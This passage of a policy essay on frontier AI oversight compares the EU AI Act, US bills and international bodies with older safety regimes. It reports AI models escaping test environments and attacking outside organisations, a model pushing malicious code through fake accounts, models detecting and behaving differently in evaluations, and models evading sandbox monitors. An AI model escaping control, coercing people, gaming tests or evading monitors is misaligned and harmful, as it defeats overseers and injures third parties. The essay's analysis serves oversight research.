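None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a bipartisan June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

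Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this divided government to favour a light law that deals with the main concerns without slowing innovation. The administration has also been considering a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which could give the administration a reason to resist a new regulator.

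### Voluntary commitments or binding rules

Companies can change a voluntary practice in a week, while Congress may take years to amend a law. That speed is an advantage when nobody yet knows which tests work. Wang and colleagues, who criticize the 2023 pledges, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits. A rigid rule could also make labs spend their safety budgets on an outdated test.

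Supporters of binding rules answer that companies will keep only the promises that suit them. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The groups cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and said that labs had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

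The American record supports compulsory disclosure and outside access more than detailed technical rules. After 17 months of pledges, researchers using public documents could not tell whether most signatories were protecting their model weights. METR's review produced specific findings because its researchers could test the system directly. A law could guarantee such access without specifying which tests evaluators run. Someone would still need the authority to act on a bad result. At present, acting on one means issuing an export-control order or making a phone call.

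A federal law could also turn out weaker than what exists now. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and argued that the draft might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

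## Frontier AI across borders

Even under a weak federal law, American labs would have binding duties abroad. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Other international arrangements for frontier AI cover more of the world, but none can compel a lab to do anything.

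### What the EU requires and who signed its code

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, began in August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The American state laws start at ten times that figure, so the Act can cover models that those laws miss.

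Independent experts drafted a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

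The law binds these companies whether or not they sign. But the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Meta is therefore at a small disadvantage for staying out, unlike companies that stay out of the White House accord.

### What the Commission can do to a lab

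Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers during talks to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

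The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum under the American state laws. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can keep a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that it can at most impose fines. The text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, contradicts his first claim because it lets the Commission request a restriction or recall. Scannell's other point, that a recall may achieve little once people have downloaded a model and can run their own copies, is harder to answer.

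The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical discussions with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office reserves its formal powers for cases in which these discussions are not enough. This approach could resolve minor problems quickly, but it could also create the kind of close working relationship that the FAA had with Boeing.

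The European Commission's AI Office is small for its job. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. A panel of 60 outside experts can help with evaluations and warn the office about dangerous models. In October the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control.

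### The first cases and the research exemption

Two such escapes have become the Act's first test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's incident from a company blog post.

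OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

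The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. Both labs lost control of their models before release, so if the exemption covers everything a lab does before then, it covers both incidents. The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, which helps the Commission. But neither lab has said it meant to test its models on Hugging Face or the other victims, so lawyers can argue about whether an accidental escape counts as a real-world test.

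Pistillo (2025), who works at the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act starts to apply when a lab puts a model to work inside the company, unless the lab built the model and uses it solely for scientific research. Research and testing before that point fall outside the Act. The argument rests partly on a definition that covers supplying an AI system for a company's "own use in the Union". That wording applies more clearly to a lab that uses a system in Dublin than to one that uses it only in San Francisco, though another clause covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

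The Commission may not need to win that argument, because developers of the most advanced models must manage risks throughout a model's life, including before its release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This approach would be strongest if the escaped model, or a version of it, later went on sale in Europe. It would be harder to apply to a lab that kept a dangerous model for its own use.

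The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants a clear answer sooner and thinks the law needs amending if the exemption is as broad as some fear. Amending it would be the safest fix, because a court could take years to settle the question.

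The Commission must also consider how Washington would respond. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Labs have some leverage too, because the EU can put pressure only on labs that want to offer their models there. They can delay a model's release in Europe, and in 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer a new Llama model there, citing unpredictable regulation.

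### The network of national institutes

Governments have also tried to agree on how to test models. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on standard sets of questions. According to the network, the teams recorded settings such as the randomness of the model's answers and the limit on their length. Different settings can give the same model different scores, so a government can't safely rely on a foreign test without knowing the settings used.

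The second exercise checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems. Britain, Japan and Singapore led both. Neither the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) nor the summary of the third exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names the United States among the participants.

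The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025 and gave it a narrower focus on standards and national security. That December, the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It does not mention American policy, though the timing suggests a connection between the American change and the network's new name.

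The network survived the change of government in Washington, and the United States was still a member in July 2026. That month the institutes met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, covering how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network counts as alive by Gray's standard for international organisations. However, it cannot make a lab hand over a model, and among its members, only the EU can use the AI Act's powers to do so.

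### Shanghai and the September statement

China is building its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries it does not name. China says the body will promote cooperation and global governance, but nothing announced at the signing gives it a right to inspect models or punish developers.

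Two months later, leaders and ministers from 21 other governments and the European Commission asked for more. Their joint statement, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls for compulsory testing before release and for outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI passes agreed thresholds.

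Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore were among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). But Britain and France may not oppose the idea. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement, and France had asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security.

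| Arrangement | United States | China | Others missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Member | Absent | India |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Absent | Member | No G7 country among the founders named |
| September statement | Did not sign | Did not sign | Britain, France, Japan, India |

No row of the table includes both leading AI powers. Each has reason to avoid a body led by the other, which could shape the body's rules and might learn about its members' technology. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Wall Street Journal that the American president seemed to care only about beating China (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*).

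Smaller countries can still belong to more than one group. Singapore, for example, is in the institute network and signed the September statement. Such countries can share one group's testing methods with another, but they can't bind American or Chinese labs. If any of the three groups adopted a strict rule, labs in the United States, China or both would not be bound by it and could take customers from labs that complied. The ozone treaty's negotiators worried about this kind of leakage.

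### Certifying countries and limiting trade

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed dealing with leakage through an international organisation that would set minimum standards and certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license and inspect its own labs, and the organisation would judge whether that government's laws and enforcement were good enough, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators.

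Members would enforce the standards by refusing imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. A lab would then want a strict regulator at home, as well-run airlines in countries on the EU's safety list do. The proposal excludes military AI, which makes it easier for governments to accept but leaves some of the most dangerous uses uncovered.

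A trade ban deters countries only if it covers most of the market, and the two countries most likely to resist inspection, the United States and China, are also the hardest to exclude. If the September signatories refused AI products from the United States, they would lose access to most of the best models and invite tariffs in return. Supporters can reply that the organisation could start with standards both powers already accept and delay the trade limits until enough large economies have joined. For AI, an entry threshold like the ozone treaty's would probably require both countries to join.

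Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI system had helped design a car or write its software, just as they would have struggled to identify goods made using CFCs. Limits on chips, cloud computing and direct access to models would be easier to apply.

### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI made the best-known version of this proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted an international authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would check the project's security, test its systems against safety standards and limit their use if necessary.

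A treaty would have to give inspectors the right to enter data centres and require members to respond to violations. Governments could cut off a violator's supply of chips or impose sanctions, acting jointly or through the Security Council. The body described in the September statement would be weaker, since it would verify compliance but would only convene governments if AI crossed a threshold, not require them to act.

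Unlike the IAEA, an AI agency would mainly have to inspect the leading powers. The United States and China could each veto sanctions against itself. Both countries would also worry that inspectors might steal model weights, which a thief can copy without taking the originals.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Each inspected the other's bases and watched it destroy weapons. Either side could respond to cheating by resuming its own programme, so neither depended on the Security Council to enforce the treaty. The same threat could support an American–Chinese agreement on AI, provided both sides could detect cheating before it gave the cheater a decisive lead. But AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating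 it.

### Monitoring chips and data centres

Chips come closest to giving AI inspectors something physical to count, because a large training run needs so many of them. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and manages 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips but almost eight years on 1,000. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

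*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Each chip would occasionally save evidence of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether the saved evidence matched the record. If 1% of a country's chips had worked on a secret run and kept evidence of it, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

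The sample is useful only if inspectors know where all the chips are. A government could declare most of them and hide the rest, as Iraq did with its nuclear work, so inspectors would need sales records from chip factories. Governments that control exports of chips and chip-making machines could enforce the rules by refusing to supply a country that would not account for its purchases.

Better training methods may be a bigger problem than hidden chips. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a model that once required 10²⁶ operations would need about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. The data centre with 1,000 chips could then train it in three and a half months.

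Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to monitor many more companies, and eventually universities and small firms. Supporters can fairly reply that the same improvements help the largest data centres, so the most capable models may still come from places that inspectors can find. Monitoring would then give governments early warning of new dangers, even if it could not stop smaller developers from reaching the same capabilities a few years later.

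### A consortium of evaluators

Government institutes and private evaluators could start by testing models together, without a treaty. They would use shared methods to measure dangerous capabilities, the strength of a model's safeguards and the lab's ability to keep control of the model. Labs would have a reason to take part because they could take one set of tests instead of repeating similar ones for each government. The institute network's guidance already includes some of these methods.

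The consortium could not punish anyone, so national regulators would have to act on its findings, for example by refusing to approve a model or, in the EU, requesting its withdrawal. Labs could also keep the evaluators out or show them only part of a system, as they can now. Adding evaluators from more countries might make labs more reluctant to give access, because each additional team increases the risk of a leak.

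The EU can reduce this problem because it can demand access and appoint independent experts to evaluate models. It could draw some of these experts from the consortium, and other governments could use any results the Commission could share. Evaluators do not need permission to test models that the public can download, including those from Chinese developers that have not signed the EU's code. To test a model that a lab keeps entirely to itself outside Europe, they would still need an invitation or help from the government where the lab is based.

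## Which conditions the lasting arrangements shared, and whether AI meets them

Six conditions recur in the histories of the older fields. The table lists nuclear power and chemicals separately because the two industries backed their rules so differently. The evaluator column refers to whoever does the main checking.

| | Standard that people can measure | Information that does not depend on the inspected party's goodwill | Sanction that exit does not escape | Evaluators not chosen and paid by those they check | Members lose when another member fails | Rules keep up with the technology |
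|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (INPO) | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Present |
| Chemicals, before 2005 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial |
| Civil aviation | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Securities brokers | Present | Present | Present | Absent until 1996, then partial | Absent | Present |
| Company audits | Present | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent | Partial |
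| Merchant shipping | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Nuclear safeguards | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial |
| Ozone treaty | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Present |

These marks are judgements, and some could reasonably be different. INPO gets only a "partial" for measurement because its grades depend on inspectors' opinions and outsiders can't check them. The last column is the least certain, because reactors and ships changed so slowly that slow rules did little damage.

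### Failures that fit the pattern and cases that break it

Several failures followed directly from a missing condition. Enron's auditor depended on Enron's fees, and the Erika's owner could take the ship to another classification society. On Nasdaq, committees of dealers decided whether to discipline other dealers. The early chemical programme lacked four of the six conditions, and its members cut pollution no faster than comparable companies outside it.

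Some arrangements marked as partly meeting a condition also had serious weaknesses that the mark doesn't show. At Davis-Besse, in the Boeing 737 MAX case and aboard the Erika, a second inspector relied on information from the company or the first inspector. Nuclear inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions until the country had tested a bomb.

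The ozone treaty is an exception to the pattern, because it has the best row in the table but no inspectors. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the air, and this replaced much of the work inspectors would have done. Brokers are the opposite exception, because they had a measurable standard, public prices and compulsory membership, yet investors overpaid for years because the wrong people decided which cases to pursue.

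Auditing and ship inspection have lasted for decades even though clients choose and pay their inspectors, so oversight can evidently survive without independent evaluators, though it was less effective without them. Shared losses were also not enough by themselves. The Bhopal disaster hurt the whole chemical industry, but most companies still had little reason to spend money on cleaner plants.

None of the six conditions would have saved the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after an election while Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The American audit inspectorate kept its legal duties but lost money and staff when its government supervisor changed its approach. The table has no column for political support because designers can't write it into the rules, although they can make that support harder to withdraw.

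### Models that recognise tests

Frontier AI has many quantitative measures. Laws use the number of computing operations in training, and evaluators score models on hacking and biology tasks. A safety standard also needs test results that predict what a model will do when people use it, and it is becoming harder to show that they do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

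A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. The 96% figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary work. If the model considered this possibility just as often when helping real customers, doing so would not help it distinguish tests from real use, and its behaviour in tests might still be typical.

Other evidence suggests that models do behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic examined transcripts of its own behavioural audits with tools that read a model's internal states. A judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, an earlier model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company disclosed almost nothing about the size or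 direction of the effect. The direction matters because a model that behaves better in tests is a much bigger problem for regulators than one that behaves worse.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment measured behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, which is more worrying than a rise would have been. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

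OpenAI researchers found the opposite in more realistic conditions. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially. Stating the correct purpose moved the score in one direction, and stating a false purpose moved it in the other. A model can therefore fail because it is wrong about what the test is for, and tests may make some models look more dangerous than they are.

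Either error undermines a standard based on passing tests. Suppose that 20% of models are unsafe, that safe models pass a test 95% of the time, and that unsafe ones pass 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 20% to 5%. If unsafe models learn to spot the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 19%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass, even though the test and the pass mark are the same. A failure is still informative, since it raises the probability from 20% to 33%.

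AISI's own researchers recommend giving failures that kind of weight. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. That suspicion can be wrong, and the model then uses it to excuse harming someone.

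Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less in these replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they were aware of the test. An official deciding whether to license the newer model would need to know which explanation is right.

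Licensing could even make the problem worse, because a lab that has to keep adjusting a model until it passes may end up with one that is better at recognising the test. In Gujarat, the engineers who checked the auditors' readings arrived unannounced, so factories could not clean up for the visit. AI evaluators need something similar, such as tests built from records of real work, and checks on behaviour after release. OpenAI has started tracking the gap between tests and real use. AI has only part of a measurable standard, and the part that covers behaviour is getting weaker.

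### What outsiders can find out

Government evaluators have learned a good deal about frontier models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the British institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025. The institute also published the Mythos 5 incident, although the attack had happened in its own test, and AISI (2026) describes how it then repaired its security and monitoring. By revealing its own lapse and publicly disputing a developer's explanation, AISI has acted more independently than the NASD did.

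Outsiders still depend on labs' permission for most of this knowledge. The European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act, but AISI and its American counterpart mostly test what labs choose to submit. Outsiders also can't detect an undisclosed internal model the way scientists detected CFC-11 in the air.

AI also poses a problem the older fields did not have, because a lab may not know what its own model is doing. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student about six minutes. Reading a model's written reasoning reveals less when the model can work out more without writing it down.

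In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from the weakest sandbox and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. It also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

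AI meets this condition partially at best. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor weakened faster than they had expected. A law that guarantees access to a lab's logs is still worth having, but the logs may become less informative each year.

### Sanctions, and who pays the evaluator

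The EU comes closest to having a sanction that labs can't easily escape. A developer that wants European customers can't avoid EU fines or recall requests by moving its headquarters. The American export-control order of June 2026 took one of Anthropic's models offline without any new law.

Labs have several ways out, however, such as delaying a European release or relying on the research exemption. Leaving the White House accord carries no penalty, the fines in American state laws are small, and no international body that includes both the United States and China can punish anyone. This condition is partly present in Europe and almost absent elsewhere.

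The record on evaluators is also mixed. Taxpayers fund AISI, the EU's AI Office and the American testing centre, and a lab can't replace any of them with a more lenient evaluator. But under the White House accord and the Illinois law, labs choose and pay their auditors. In practice, the evaluators with the most legal independence often have the weakest rights of access. An auditor hired by a lab may get more access, but it has a commercial reason to leave out some of what it finds.

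### Would one lab's accident hurt its rivals?

Nuclear utilities inspect each other because they share an insurance pool, so an accident at one plant can cost all of them money. AI labs have no such pool, and in the short run a rival's accident could help them.

In a hypothetical market, six labs each earn 100 a year. One has an accident and loses 20 in sales to the other five, which gain 4 each. If governments respond with rules that cost every lab 3, each rival is still better off by 1. If they respond by halting all six labs for six months, each rival loses about 50. Labs in this position would work hard to prevent one another's disasters but would have little reason to prevent one another's smaller accidents, which are early signs of disasters.

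The events of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether oversight will cover the whole industry. The June export-control order restricted only Anthropic's models, so its competitors were free to take its customers. The investigations that the European Commission was preparing in December concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. But campaign groups responded to that summer's incidents by asking the Senate for binding rules on the whole industry, and in September, leaders and ministers from 21 governments called for compulsory testing of all frontier models.

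A severe accident would probably hurt every AI developer, as Three Mile Island hurt the whole nuclear industry. However, Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, that Hiroshima, later bomb tests and accidents such as Chernobyl created a level of public fear of nuclear technology that AI may never provoke. Customers might also blame one company rather than AI itself, as they could blame Boeing when regulators grounded one of its models and left other aircraft flying.

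Governments could give each lab a reason to care about the others' safety by passing a law that requires every lab to help pay for the damage from any lab's accident, as reactor owners must. For now, labs share a loss only when the accident is very large.

### Two months between models

When AISI ran its cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model was Mythos 5. By 12 November the company had moved to version 5.1 and then 5.2, roughly one new version every two months. The table compares that pace with how long some well-known repairs took after each problem became public.

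| Problem | Repair | Time taken | New models in that time, at one every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Founding of INPO | 9 months | 4 |
| Enron's bankruptcy, 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 months | 4 |
| Sinking of the Erika, 1999 | Two surveyors at major surveys of old tankers | 19 months | 9 |
| First 737 MAX crash, 2018 | New certification law | 26 months | 13 |
| Study of Nasdaq prices, 1994 | SEC settlement order | 27 months | 13 |
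| Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol | 6 years | 36 |

Even the quickest repairs would have come four AI model releases late. Founding INPO or passing a law only started the work. The Nasdaq repair took six years if counted from when the brokers' association first discussed the pricing convention.

Many new versions change little, so the comparison exaggerates how often rules would need rewriting. But an important change can come with a small increase in version number. Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to peralice's warning about a test, while Fable 5.2 reacted strongly. This result also made peralice's four-day-old post outdated.

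Private organizations can change their practices this quickly. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring within months of METR's review, and FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it files them with the SEC. Legislation is slower. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three bills in Congress, would start 18 months after passage, or about nine models later. Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, calls the gap between technical progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge" in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

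Lawmakers can narrow the gap by putting powers and duties in the law and leaving test methods to a body that can revise them in weeks. No such body has binding authority over American labs yet, so few AI rules are both binding and quick to revise.

### The dispute over analogies

All these comparisons assume that we can learn something about AI from older technologies. Many critics doubt it, especially when the comparison is with nuclear weapons. People can copy and hide software, while uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. The main powers are rivals with no shared view of the danger, and AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

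Vermeer takes these differences seriously but still finds history useful. He compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which he chose mainly because influential people already wanted to copy parts of their governance. In his account, the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may fit. If it is dangerous but cheap, genetic engineering is the better guide.

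In the 1970s, genetic researchers widely respected a pause on risky experiments while they agreed on safety guidelines. They were a small community with a narrow technical question. Later attempts to restrain the editing of human embryos involved more people, more money and harder ethical disputes, and a scientist created gene-edited babies anyway. Vermeer thinks a pause on AI would fail without agreement on the risks, and notes that even many who signed the 2023 proposal for a pause ignored it.

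Vermeer uses encryption as a warning about trying to control software. The American government restricted encryption with export controls, but these could not stop people from sharing algorithms and programs. He advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that relies heavily on controlling the spread of model weights. His advice supports monitoring chips, although cheaper training would gradually move AI out of his nuclear category and into the one where governments have less that they can control.

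*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. It found that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts for analyzing rivalry, and past failures show what to avoid. Bold proposals from the past also make similar ones easier to discuss today. One of them, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Some researchers argue that it failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI agency led by the United States or China could face the same suspicion.

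The review's sample favours its conclusion, because the review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, and scholars who thought the comparison worthless had less reason to write one. However, the review reports the critics' objections at length, and much of the research it covers rejects copying the International Atomic Energy Agency directly.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich questions whether the nuclear case was as simple as the critics suggest. There was no clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and her paper *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes most proliferation crises as disputes about where that line lay. The agency's founders also faced an uncertain future, and governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Röhrlich concludes that history offers lessons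 but not a plan to copy.

The objections that AI is privately owned and that it is software have less force against comparisons with the other older fields. Private companies run most nuclear plants in the United States, and they make aircraft, sell shares, audit accounts and operate ships. The fault in the 737 MAX involved software that the regulator did not understand, and inspectors of brokers and auditors deal almost entirely with records. Rivalry is the most serious of the three objections, because the nuclear safeguards system has repeatedly failed when a great power protected a violator. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council for enforcement could fail in the same way.

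The lessons most likely to carry over to AI are about people and organisations. Accountants, ship surveyors and pollution auditors do very different work, but all have softened their findings for paying clients. An AI evaluator's client can also hire someone else. A second opinion based on separate evidence should be valuable for AI too, because one misleading source can affect two evaluators in any field. Lessons that depend on counting a physical substance carry over only to chips and data centres, and the ozone treaty's air measurements have no good equivalent for AI.

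Vermeer quotes a warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Comparing very different fields helps a little, because a lesson that appears in shipping, accounting and pollution control is less likely to depend on something peculiar to one of them.

### Why seven cases cannot prove that a condition is necessary

A condition is necessary if no arrangement can succeed without it, so one counterexample disproves a claim of necessity, but no number of matching cases can prove it. For each of the six conditions, the table has a counterexample to the claim that arrangements need it merely to survive. Responsible Care has lasted since the 1980s, although four of the conditions were missing at first, and audits and shipping have outlived many disasters without shared losses. The last condition is never marked "absent" in the table, but slow rules have clearly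 not ended any of these arrangements.

Effectiveness is harder to test because nobody knows how much harm most of these arrangements prevented, and several have almost no non-members to compare with members.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Suppose 80% of all oversight arrangements, successful or not, share a feature that makes no difference. Seven successful ones chosen at random would all have it 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Only a comparison with failed arrangements would show that the feature made no difference, and a sample of famous survivors includes no failures. The seven fields here are also not a random sample, since they have unusually good records of what went wrong.

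The cases also cover too few combinations of conditions. Six conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and the table has eight rows. The conditions also tend to occur together. Governments that could impose heavy sanctions often paid for independent inspectors too, so it is hard to tell which helped. Whoever fills in such a table also knows how each case turned out, and may be quicker to mark a condition absent where there was a scandal.

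Changes within a single field are better evidence, because more stays the same. The brokers' association became stricter after the SEC took disciplinary decisions away from its local committees, though several other reforms happened at the same time. The Gujarat experiment avoids most of these problems, because the researchers randomly chose which factories came under the new audit rules. Of the six conditions, only the independence of evaluators has passed a randomized test. A government could repeat the experiment with AI auditors by paying them and assigning them at random for some models, and letting the labs choose their auditors for others.
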